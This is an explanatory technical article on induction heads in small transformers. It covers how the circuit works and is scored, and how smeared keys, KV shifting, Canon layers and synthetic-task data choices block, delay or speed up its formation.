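# Blocking, delaying and speeding up induction head formation in small transformers

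## What an induction head is and how its formation is measured

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It completes repeated sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments in which a language model takes in and predicts text. If token A is followed by token B and A appears again later, the head attends back to B and raises the probability that B comes next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) identified and named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, while reverse-engineering very small models at the AI company Anthropic. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the heads appear suddenly, early in training, just as models become much better at using their context.

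One hypothesis is that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input without changing its weights. Researchers have tested this by blocking, delaying or speeding up the formation of induction heads during training, then looking at what else changed in the model.

### Attention, as far as the circuit needs it

At each position in a text, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, in nats if the logarithm is natural. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss.

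A transformer keeps a vector for each position, which in a small model is a list of several hundred numbers. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer adds to it. The model then converts the final vector into one score (a logit) per vocabulary item, and the scores into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel, in which an early layer writes along some directions of the vector and a later layer reads from the same directions.

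Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. From the residual stream $x_i$ at position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each by multiplying $x_i$ with its own matrix of learned weights. The attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$, which is either $i$ itself or somewhere before it, is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l)}.$$

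The head then sums the values $v_j$, weighted by $a_{ij}$, multiplies the sum by one more matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$. Loosely, the key is a label on each earlier position, the query describes the label to look for, and the value is the content to be moved. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, while values, which have separate weights, determine what it moves.

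Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained have twelve per layer. In an ordinary transformer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows the heads and processes each position separately. Much of the early work uses attention-only models, which leave out the MLPs because nobody could yet explain them well.

### "Mrs Dursley ... Mrs"

Both Anthropic papers use the opening of the first Harry Potter book as example text. Suppose that, in that text, the model has processed "Mrs Dursley" and some other words, and has now reached a second "Mrs". Suppose also that "Dursley" is one token, although real tokenisers split it.

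Induction starts with a previous-token head in the first layer. At every position, this head attends to the previous position and copies the identity of the token there into the current position's residual stream. At "Dursley", the residual stream then encodes both that token and the previous one, "Mrs", along different directions.

The induction head, in the second layer, computes its keys from the directions that the previous-token head wrote to. The key at "Dursley" therefore encodes "comes after Mrs". The query at the second "Mrs" is computed from that token, so it matches this key, and most of the attention goes to "Dursley". The head's value weights then extract the identity of the attended token, and the head's output raises the logit of "Dursley". Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the first head's output feeds into the second head's keys.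 Together, the two heads form the induction circuit.

An induction head works regardless of which tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tested the description more strictly in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published alongside their paper. In two-layer models, Redwood replaced a head's actual attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the loss increase from removing the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending exactly to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches of a single token (and otherwise to the start of the text) recovered about 65%. Letting it match on two tokens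 in a row raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect on loss unexplained.

Induction heads can also be built another way. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a mechanism in which the earlier head looks up the *position* of the previous "Mrs" and the later head attends to the next position. This requires positional information in the residual stream, which their own models lack.

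### Why one layer is not enough

A head in the first layer computes its keys directly from the token encodings. The key at "Dursley" can reflect "Dursley" and perhaps its position, but no earlier head has added information about the preceding token. The attention score between two positions therefore depends on the tokens at those positions, while induction also requires information about the token before the attended position.

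One-layer attention-only models also copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues show that such a model reduces to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus "skip-trigrams", rules of the form "if A occurred somewhere earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". By their measure, ten of the twelve heads in a one-layer model were mostly copying. Such a head can make "Dursley" more likely after "Mrs" if it learned from the training data that such a name plausibly follows such a title. On random tokens, these learned associations give it no basis for a prediction.

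Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove a formal version of this limit in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. The task is to output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. They measure a transformer's size as the number of heads $h$ times the vector dimension $m$ times the bits of numerical precision $p$. They prove that a one-layer transformer solving the task on inputs of length $n$ needs $hmp = \Omega(n)$, so its size must grow at least in proportion to the input length. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and precision that grows only as $\log n$, for a vocabulary no larger than $n$.

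The proof uses a communication problem in which Alice holds $k$ bits, Bob holds a position in her list and wants the bit there, and only Alice may send a message. She must send at least $k$ bits because she does not know which one Bob wants. The model's input interleaves Alice's bits with $k$ symbols from Bob, which are all zeros except for a question mark just before the bit he wants, and ends with another question mark. Any model that does induction will output the bit Bob wants at that last position. In a single attention layer, the output there is a weighted average whose terms each depend on one token, so Alice can add up her own terms and send Bob the totals, using a number of bits proportional to $hmp$, and he can finish the calculation. Therefore $hmp$ must be at least proportional to $k$. The argument fails with a second layer because the key at one of Alice's tokens may then also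 depend on Bob's token next to it.

The theorem allows any function after the attention step, so adding an MLP there would not help. It does not rule out a very large single layer succeeding on short texts. The limitation comes more from the keys than from depth, which is why the smeared-key models of 2022, in which each key includes some of the previous position's key, could form induction heads with one layer.

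### Scoring heads and scoring models

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour, because a head's function is hard to read from the weights once MLPs are involved. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must show *prefix matching* (it attends to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated) and *copying* (its output raises the logit of the token it attends to).

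To compute the prefix-matching score, they generate 25 random tokens, repeat them four times, and average the attention the head gives to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one. A score near 1 means the head gives nearly all of its attention to that token. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use 50 random tokens repeated once and average over 1,000 sequences, so scores from different papers may not match exactly. A similar measure identifies previous-token heads by averaging the attention from each token of ordinary text to the one before it.

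The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how much of the head's boost to the logits goes to the attended token. A head can score high on prefix matching and low on copying. One head that Olsson and colleagues describe in a 13-billion-parameter model helps with translation and scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Some of their larger models also contain heads with good prefix matching and negative copying scores, which by the definition are not induction heads. A high prefix-matching score alone is evidence of where a head attends, but little evidence of what it does with the information there.

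The in-context score measures the whole model. It is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts, and a higher value means that the model gains more from the extra context. Olsson and colleagues' formula subtracts the 50th from the 500th, so a gain of 0.4 nats is −0.4, though their prose sometimes uses 50th minus 500th. Yin and Steinhardt also flip the sign, and call the score the "token-loss difference".

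### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without, and the full-scale models had 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They took 200 snapshots of each small model and 14 or 15 of each full-scale model.

In every model with more than one layer, the in-context score stayed below 0.15 nats at first, then rose to about 0.4 roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training and stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the typical token at position 500 about one and a half times the probability it gives the typical token at position 50. Over the same period, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply from near zero. The loss curve also shows a bump, a short interval of unusually steep improvement and the only place where the curve is not convex. None of these changes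 appeared in one-layer models.

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed at about 1 to 3 billion tokens in their small models. People usually give this figure too much weight, since it applies to particular training runs. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that batch size and context length predict when the heads form, while model size makes no difference.

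The predictions for single tokens are more informative. During the phase change, the models got much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which recurs in the Harry Potter passage. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley". A model that has just acquired working induction heads should make this mistake.

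After the phase change, the in-context score is about the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score doesn't capture that because it measures the difference between positions 50 and 500. The score can also rise when a model is damaged. Removing most of the heads that are not induction heads raised it, apparently because the model lost other ways of predicting tokens that it could also predict by copying, and so had more to gain from copying.

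### Two things called in-context learning

The in-context score measures one kind of in-context learning, the fall in loss as the context grows. The more familiar kind is few-shot performance, where the prompt gives a few worked examples of a task and the model has to do the next one. Olsson and colleagues chose the first because it does not depend on which tasks are chosen, and they expected the two to correlate on average.

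Yin and Steinhardt found that the token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy often depend on different heads. They disabled different groups of heads in twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the larger models, induction heads mattered more for the token-loss difference, while few-shot accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 that suppressed copying in a one-billion-parameter model also suggest that the in-context score mostly tracks copying. A result stated in nats is therefore poor evidence about few-shot learning, and much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating it as good evidence.

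Few-shot tasks can be extractive or abstractive. In an extractive task, the answer appears in the prompt. Each example might list three words and then repeat the one that is a day of the week, so that the correct answer to "lamp, Friday, river:" is "Friday". In an abstractive task, the model has to produce an answer that is not in the prompt, such as "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) is about how the ability to do abstractive tasks develops during training.

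Literal induction solves neither example. The current token is a colon, and the earlier colons were followed by some other day, or by Athens and Beijing. To cover such cases, Olsson and colleagues need a looser version of the circuit, one that matches tokens similar to the current one and predicts something similar to what followed them. In their 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that pass the strict test on random tokens and also do something like this looser matching. One attends to the corresponding word in another language. Another handles lines such as "March snake: 0", where the number encodes the combination of categories (a month and an animal, a colour and a fruit), and places about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Olsson and colleagues picked these heads by hand and offer them only to make the idea plausible. Even the second head's task is easier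 than naming Cairo, because the right number is usually somewhere in the prompt.

### What timing and ablation leave open

Induction heads and in-context learning appear together in dozens of models. This is unlikely to be chance, but both could have a shared cause. The most serious candidate, which Olsson and colleagues raise, is that a model may first learn to compose layers during the phase change, passing information from an early head to a later one through the residual stream. Induction heads need this ability, but so would many other mechanisms, and those might account for part of the improvement in in-context learning. This concern is greater for larger models, which have more heads available for other kinds of composition.

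There are also lesser reasons for caution. Fifteen snapshots are too few to show that two changes in a large model coincide. Each of the 34 models was trained only once, and all models on a given dataset saw the same texts in the same order, although a second dataset of only books gave similar results. The learning rate was still warming up over the first 1.5 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with the start of the change in the small models.

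A researcher can rule out a shared cause directly in a simple enough model. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the training of a minimal transformer to 19 quantities. The loss falls as three of them grow, and those three together form an induction head. When only these three could change, the head still emerged, slightly sooner. Nobody has a comparable list of quantities for a real language model.

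Ablation, the removal of a component, gives stronger evidence than timing. Olsson and colleagues removed single heads from their small models more than 50,000 times across snapshots, and found that almost all of the in-context score in the attention-only models came from induction heads. They call the evidence for models with MLPs only suggestive, and they had no ablations for the full-scale models. Their main method also deletes a head's output but keeps every later head's attention pattern as it was before the deletion. A previous-token head contributes to the induction circuit by shaping a later head's attention pattern, so this method understates its importance.

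Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, point out that removing an induction head from a finished model shows that the behaviour needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. The model might have learned the same behaviour by another route if induction heads had been unable to form. Induction heads might also help the model learn a later mechanism and then fall out of use. Ablating them at the end of training would then have no effect, even though the model could not have learned that mechanism without them.

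Telling these cases apart requires changing the training run. If a model that cannot form induction heads still learns to answer "Cairo", the ability does not require induction heads, even if ordinary models use them for it. If the ability disappears when induction heads are blocked, or appears earlier or later when they do, a shared cause becomes less plausible, provided the intervention changed little besides the induction heads.

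## 2022: smeared keys let one-layer models form induction heads

In addition to their ablations, Olsson and colleagues changed the transformer architecture to make induction heads easier to form, then checked whether the jump in in-context learning moved too. In an ordinary transformer, a first-layer key contains no information about the preceding token, so they added that information to the keys.

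### How smearing works

Each head $h$ in the modified model learns one extra number, $\alpha^h$. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes this number into the range from 0 to 1, and the result sets how the head blends two neighbouring keys:

$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k^h_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k^h_{j-1}.$$

Here $k^h_j$ is the ordinary key at position $j$, and $\tilde{k}^h_j$ is the smeared key that replaces it. The first token in a text has no predecessor, so it keeps its ordinary key. Queries and values don't change, so a head that attends to "Dursley" still copies "Dursley" and not "Mrs". In a one-layer model with twelve heads, the change adds twelve parameters.

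Suppose the text is a start marker followed by A B C A, and the head is at the second A. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each token's ordinary key be a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that token's own slot and 0 everywhere else. Let the query be 5 times the one-hot vector of the current token, where the 5 stands in for whatever scale a real head would learn. Writing $\sigma$ for $\sigma(\alpha^h)$, a position then scores $5\sigma$ if its own token is A, plus $5(1-\sigma)$ if the token before it is A. The attention formula turns these scores into the following weights:

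| $\sigma$ | start | A | B | C | A (current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.495 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.026 | 0.316 |
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

At $\sigma = 1$, this is an ordinary one-layer head. It attends to copies of the current token, so if it copies what it attends to, it predicts another A. At $\sigma = 0$, it attends to B, whose key is now entirely that of the preceding A. At $\sigma = 0.5$, A and the token after it match the query equally well, so the head attends equally to both. B gets more attention than A once $\sigma$ drops below 0.5, by a margin that depends on the scale of the query. At $\sigma = 0.4$, B gets 54% of the attention when the query is scaled by 5 and 96% when it is scaled by 20. Without the start marker, the first A would keep its unmixed key and tie with B at $\sigma = 0$.

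The tie at 0.5 occurs because a smeared head computes both keys with the same matrix and then adds them, so only the mixing weight distinguishes the earlier token from the later one. In the two-layer circuit, the previous-token head writes the earlier token along separate directions, and the induction head can read those and ignore the rest. A smeared head has to give up most of its access to the attended token's own key before it can do induction. This does little harm, because induction needs the attended token's identity in the value and hardly at all in the key.

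### Predictions and results

Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several major contributors, they expected some of the improvement to come early and the rest at the usual time.

The experiment compared one-layer and two-layer smeared-key models with controls that had ordinary keys and otherwise identical training. Of the one-layer models, only the smeared one went through the phase change. The two-layer smeared model went through it earlier than its control. Both results appear as curves, without numbers for how high the one-layer model's in-context score rose or how many tokens earlier the two-layer model changed.

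They write in their summary that in-context learning forms earlier in "two-layer and larger models", but the largest smeared model they present has two layers. They also trained each model only once. This matters little for the one-layer comparison, where only one model has a phase change, but more for the two-layer comparison, where the result is a difference in timing and nobody knows how much the timing varies from run to run.

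### What follows from the result

The one-layer result answers part of the worry about a shared cause. A model with a single attention layer cannot pass information from one attention layer to the next, but with smeared keys it still goes through the phase change. The jump in in-context learning can therefore happen without composition between attention layers.

The two-layer result also bears on whether composition in general, rather than induction heads, drove the improvement. Smearing doesn't obviously help a model learn composition in general. If that drove the improvement, it should have happened at the same time as before, or split into an early rise from induction and a later one from everything else. Olsson and colleagues instead describe a single phase change that comes earlier. This is decent evidence about a two-layer model, but weaker evidence about larger ones, which have more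 room for other composed mechanisms.

A one-layer smeared model forms induction heads without a previous-token head. Its keys already reflect the preceding token, and it does not seem to matter whether a learned head or a fixed rule puts that information there. Later experiments made a related substitution in two-layer models by supplying a perfect previous-token pattern throughout training.

These results don't show that in-context learning *needs* induction heads, because smearing makes them easier to form rather than blocking them. A model that learns in context when induction heads are easy to form might still have done so through another mechanism if they had been impossible. The ordinary one-layer control doesn't settle the question either. It cannot form induction heads and its in-context score stays low, but a single ordinary layer also rules out every other mechanism whose keys depend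 on neighbouring tokens, so the low score can't be attributed specifically to the lack of induction heads.

For the same reason, smearing allows more than induction. A smeared head scores each position by the token there and the token before it, and neither has to match the current token. After "Mr", for example, a head could learn to attend to whatever followed "Mrs". It could also extend the skip-trigrams of one-layer models to depend on a pair of earlier tokens instead of one. Some of the rise in the one-layer model may come from rules like these, and the phase change alone does not distinguish them from literal induction.

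The outcome measure also limits what the experiment shows. The in-context score mostly rewards copying, so the experiment shows little more than that models with an easier way to copy get better at copying sooner. This is still informative, because the score could have improved no sooner than it did without smeared keys. But the experiment does not show whether a model without induction heads could learn to answer "Cairo".

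Olsson and colleagues grade this evidence as medium for small models, with or without MLPs, and weak for large ones, both for the claim that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning and for the claim that they contribute *most* of it. They write that the experiment suggests induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning. Larger models may have other mechanisms, and the mechanism may change later in training. The experiment covers models with at most two layers, so even a grade of "weak" seems generous for large models.

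Barez and colleagues still feature the result prominently in their November 2026 survey. They treat it as causal evidence that no single finished model can provide, because the experiment intervenes on the circuit's formation. They also see it as a forerunner of later methods that control whether, or where in the network, a mechanism develops. They explain fairly why the design matters, but they state the outcome a little more broadly than the experiment supports when they say the transition moves earlier "in deeper models". They also class it with forked-run experiments, in which researchers start several training runs from one saved checkpoint and vary a single factor. But smeared models differ from their controls from the first step, so the comparison also includes anything else that smearing changes in early training.

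### KV shifting attention

Other researchers have since built similar mixing into language models, mostly to improve the models rather than to test a claim about in-context learning. Their small-scale tests reproduce the one-layer result on tasks that involve little except induction.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, redesigned attention with the induction circuit in mind. Their version mixes values as well as keys:

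$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}.$$

The model learns these four numbers separately for each head. Each pair sums to 1 at the start of training, but the numbers can then take any value, including negative ones. Induction corresponds to $\alpha_1 = 0$, $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$, where the head matches on the previous token and copies the current one. This is the same as a smeared key at $\sigma = 0$.

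Xu and colleagues prove that a single layer of this kind, with one head and vectors of dimension $d$, can implement an idealised induction head exactly. The two-layer construction they compare it with uses $2d$ dimensions and only approximates the ideal. Both results show that a particular construction works, so they do not prove that a smaller standard model must fail.

The training test used random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, in which a repeated token was always followed by the same token as before. A one-layer standard transformer struggled to learn this. A two-layer standard transformer learned it perfectly, and so did a one-layer model with KV shifting, which learned much faster and had half the parameters. Adding more standard layers, up to four, did not speed up learning. With vectors of only eight numbers, the two-layer standard model learned very poorly.

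A simplified version of the problem suggests why the shifted model is faster. Xu and colleagues fixed all the weight matrices and trained only the four mixing numbers, which tend to move towards the induction setting, although not always in a straight line. The numbers also start random, so in a model with many heads a few will begin close to that setting by chance. By contrast, a standard model has to develop two heads in different layers that work together.

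They also tested a task that requires no copying, in which the models had to memorise about 200 fixed rules of the form "after $x_1$ and $x_2$ comes $x_3$". KV shifting neither helped nor hurt. This counts against the idea that mixing neighbouring tokens speeds up all learning. It is weaker evidence about whether smeared keys have uses other than induction, because an ordinary head can already look one token back from the current position, so KV shifting adds no new ability on this task. The mixing adds sensitivity to pairs of tokens elsewhere in the text, which these rules do not involve.

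Other results from the same work do point to a general benefit. At a very high learning rate, standard models with 1.5 billion parameters diverged (training broke down) under all five random seeds that Xu and colleagues tried, while the KV-shifting models kept training under every seed. If mixing makes optimisation smoother in general, part of the earlier phase change in the two-layer smeared model might have little to do with induction. Nobody has checked this for smeared keys, which leave the values unchanged.

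KV shifting improved the larger models, but the gain is hard to attribute to induction. The average score over eight benchmarks rose from 36.5 to 38.6 for a model with 2.9 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, and from 38.1 to 38.8 for one with 19 billion parameters trained on 200 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the smaller model gained 3.6 points with worked examples in the prompt and 4.0 points without them. If the improvement were specific to few-shot learning, it would have been larger with the examples.

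The ablations raise a similar doubt, because Xu and colleagues found that shifting the values also mattered, although induction requires only shifted keys and ordinary values. In 102 of the 128 key-value pairs in the 2.9-billion-parameter model, the learned mixing numbers gave more weight to the same token in both the key and the value, either the current token or the previous one. Only 17 pairs had the arrangement induction needs, with more weight on the previous token in the key and on the current token in the value. Most of the mixing evidently served some other purpose, though 17 is not a count of the model's induction heads, since a deep model can also build them the ordinary way.

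### Canon layers and short convolutions

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, starts from the same A B … A problem. Using a whole layer of global attention to tell B that it follows A is, in his comparison, shooting a bird with a cannon. His alternative, the Canon layer, adds to each position a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and the three before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i}.$$

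The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each entry of the vector has its own weights. The layer can go before attention, before the MLP, inside the MLP, or after the computation of queries, keys and values. This last placement is the most similar to smeared keys.

Giving each entry its own weight avoids the tie in the worked example, because some entries can carry mostly the current token and others mostly the previous one. A head can then distinguish the two tokens without losing either. Allen-Zhu notes that simpler mixing, with one weight per earlier position, can make a model worse.

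In a copying test with 500 tokens, a one-layer standard transformer needed vectors of at least 128 numbers. A one-layer transformer with a Canon layer reached 100% accuracy with vectors of only 16 numbers, as did a two-layer standard transformer. The one-layer standard transformer's success at 128 is consistent with the one-layer limit, which concerns how large a single layer must be. According to Allen-Zhu, a single standard layer can succeed by gathering most of the context into one position and leaving the lookup to the MLP.

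Canon layers also help on tasks that are harder than one lookup. In one task, the model gets a shuffled list of links, each showing which item follows which, and must find the item several links away from a starting point. When each link took up 10 to 14 tokens, a standard transformer failed completely, while one with Canon layers answered accurately even at 16 links. A Canon layer covers only four tokens at a time, so it cannot be doing the matching alone. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that it gives attention better descriptions of multi-token names. The task is related to induction because each step searches for what followed an earlier item. Other gains are less closely related, such as models storing 10–15% more factual knowledge in their weights. Even Canon layers with fixed random weights helped noticeably.

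Mixing of this kind is older than smeared keys. Primer, a transformer variant from 2021, applied short convolutions (learned weighted sums over a few neighbouring positions) to queries, keys and values. Similar convolutions are standard in Mamba and several other architectures that compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory. In Allen-Zhu's tests, taking the convolution out of Mamba2 removed most of its advantage over a much simpler design. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026), a sequel on larger training runs, lists two very large open models that use such convolutions. Marin, with 535 billion parameters, convolves its keys, and Inkling, with 975 billion, convolves keys and values. Both also mix neighbouring positions in the outputs of their attention and MLP layers.

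The sequel's own transformers had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and trained on one to two trillion tokens. At 8 billion parameters, the version with Canon layers matched the standard model's final MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens. The effect on retrieval was much larger in the smallest models. Allen-Zhu scattered five people's birth years through 4,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked for one of them. With Canon layers, accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters rose from 39.8% to 93.1%. The Canon models also used less positional encoding than the standard ones, so the mixing may not account for all of that gain.

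Answering with a birth year that appears in the prompt is close to what an induction head does. Allen-Zhu also tested a task that takes one more step. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and then asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33% accuracy. Transformers with 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters stayed near that level, with or without Canon layers, and those with 8 billion reached only about 50%.

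## 2022 to 2024: changing a synthetic task to hasten, delay or prevent the circuit

The smeared-key experiments changed the model. Other researchers changed only the data, which is hard to do cleanly with ordinary text. Removing repeated names from a corpus, for example, also changes its vocabulary, topics and predictability. In a synthetic task, researchers can set each statistic separately. The models are also small enough to train hundreds of times, so researchers can measure how much the outcome varies from run to run.

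In each of these controlled tasks, the context contains earlier instances of the current item along with their answers. The best way to use the context is to find those instances and copy their answers, so in-context learning and match-and-copy are the same thing by construction. The experiments can show what helps or hinders copying, but not whether answering "Cairo" depends on it.

### Images and labels

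*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence has eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the model must predict. Each character keeps the same label throughout training. The model can therefore memorise each character's label, which Chan and colleagues call in-weights learning, or look for the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label.

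Separate tests measured in-context and in-weights learning. The in-context test showed the model two characters it had never seen, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. In the in-weights test, the characters had their usual labels, but the character the model had to label did not appear earlier in the sequence.

The main setting was *burstiness*, the tendency of an item to recur within a short stretch. In a bursty sequence, the final character also appears three times among the first eight. A second character appears three times too, so naming the most common label isn't enough. In a non-bursty sequence, all the characters are drawn at random from about 1,600, so the final one has an earlier match in only about one sequence in 200. The more bursty sequences the training data contained, the better the models did on the in-context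 test and the worse they did on the in-weights test.

With 90% of sequences bursty, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened memorisation. Part of the reason was that the model saw each character less often, but even after the same number of exposures per character, the model with 1,600 was much slower to memorise them. Using several different drawings of each character also favoured in-context learning, because it hindered memorising more than matching.

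In these experiments, every character was equally common, and no model kept both abilities. Chan and colleagues then made some characters much more common than others, with the frequency of the $x$-th most common character proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0$, the models learned only in context. As $\alpha$ rose, they memorised the ten most common characters and became worse at using the context. Around $\alpha = 1$, they did both well, although they never memorised the rare characters. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

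### A version with two layers

Chan and colleagues measured accuracy in twelve-layer models, but accuracy alone does not reveal the circuit behind it. Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, used a simpler network with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a small MLP that picks the label. Reddy also replaced the drawings with random vectors. By default, a sequence has eight item-label pairs, and there are 32 possible labels. Items and labels are separate tokens, so copying the right label requires the full induction circuit.

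This network reproduced the main effects. More item classes, more copies of the final item's class in the sequence, and more variation within a class favoured reading labels from the context over memorising them. An exponent of 1 again allowed the network to do both.

Reddy's network always ended up memorising when some of the training sequences were non-bursty. Reddy had expected this, because memorising can bring the loss to zero, but copying cannot when some sequences contain nothing to copy. But Chan and colleagues had earlier got in-context learning with 10% non-bursty sequences, so this result does not hold for every model and training length.

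Reddy also trained the network on data that included both non-bursty sequences, which require memorisation, and sequences of entirely new items with random labels, which only copying can solve. The network learned both solutions, so the usual trade-off does not mean that a small network can learn only one. The trade-off may arise because whichever solution is learned first leaves little loss for the other to reduce.

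### Why the circuit forms suddenly

Reddy's training curves have a slow phase followed by a jump. During the slow phase, the network learns to guess among the eight labels in the context instead of all 32, which raises its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. At the jump, the two halves of the induction circuit appear together.

To explain the jump, Reddy wrote down a simplified loss with three adjustable strengths. Call them $b$, for how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token; $m$, for how strongly the second layer matches items; and $c$, for how well the final classifier recognises a label that reaches it. With $N$ pairs in the context and $L$ possible labels,

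$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\right),$$

$$z = \frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,c, \qquad z' = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,c, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^{b}}{e^{b}+N}.$$

Here $y$ is the attention score of the correct label. The logit of the correct label exceeds those of the other labels in the context by $z$, and those of labels not in the context by $z'$.

Training starts with all three strengths at zero, where the loss is $\log 32 \approx 3.47$ nats. While $c$ is zero, both margins are zero whatever the attention does, so changing $b$ or $m$ has no effect. Changing $b$ also has no effect while $m$ is zero. Only $c$ can improve at first, and it improves slowly because it can only rule out the 24 absent labels, which lowers the loss to $\log 8 \approx 2.08$ at best. As $c$ grows, changing $m$ begins to affect the loss, and as $m$ grows, changing $b$ does too. Each strength makes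 the next one more useful, and the loss suddenly falls. In this account, attention to the previous token develops last, although it is the first step when the finished circuit runs.

The formula also implies that $c$ has no initial slope to follow if the context contains every possible label exactly once, because $L$ then equals $N$ and there are no absent labels to rule out. Reddy trained a pared-down version of the network on such data with six random seeds. Two runs learned to copy, and the other four settled into a worse solution. The full network learned to copy reliably when $L$ was larger than $N$, but not when the two were equal. So in this task, the crude partial solution of ruling out absent labels helps the circuit form.

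Reddy also tested whether the network must first learn to attend to labels in general. Removing the parameter for this from the same pared-down version did not prevent the jump. The simplified loss omits a lot, including the noise of training on random batches. Reddy notes that some language models use the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them, which could provide much of $c$ from the start and make the slow phase unnecessary.

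### The race with memorisation

Models might switch from memorising to copying because they run out of capacity to memorise, or because copying becomes faster to learn. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) try to distinguish these explanations with an even simpler model. It has one attention layer followed by an MLP, and each token contains both an item and its label. The model therefore needs no previous-token head and implements only the matching and copying half of an induction circuit.

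Before training, Nguyen and Reddy fixed a set of $K$ items and gave each a label of +1 or −1. Each sequence had 100 labelled items, followed by a repeat of one of them without its label. The network memorised the labels when $K$ was below about 10,000, and copied the missing label from earlier in the sequence when $K$ was well above that.

They explain this by treating the answer as a sum of two contributions, one from the MLP, which memorises, and one from the attention head, which copies. The head has a matching strength $\beta$ and an output strength $w$, which early in training follow

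$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{r}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - s\,w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{r}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

The quantity $r$ is the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label. It starts at about one half and falls as the MLP memorises. (The factor $s$, between 0 and 1, also depends on the MLP.) Because $r$ is a factor in both equations, memorising slows the growth of the copying head. If the MLP finishes memorising first, $r$ reaches zero and the head never forms, even though the architecture allows it. Copying has no comparable effect on memorising until the head has formed, after which memorising slows sharply.

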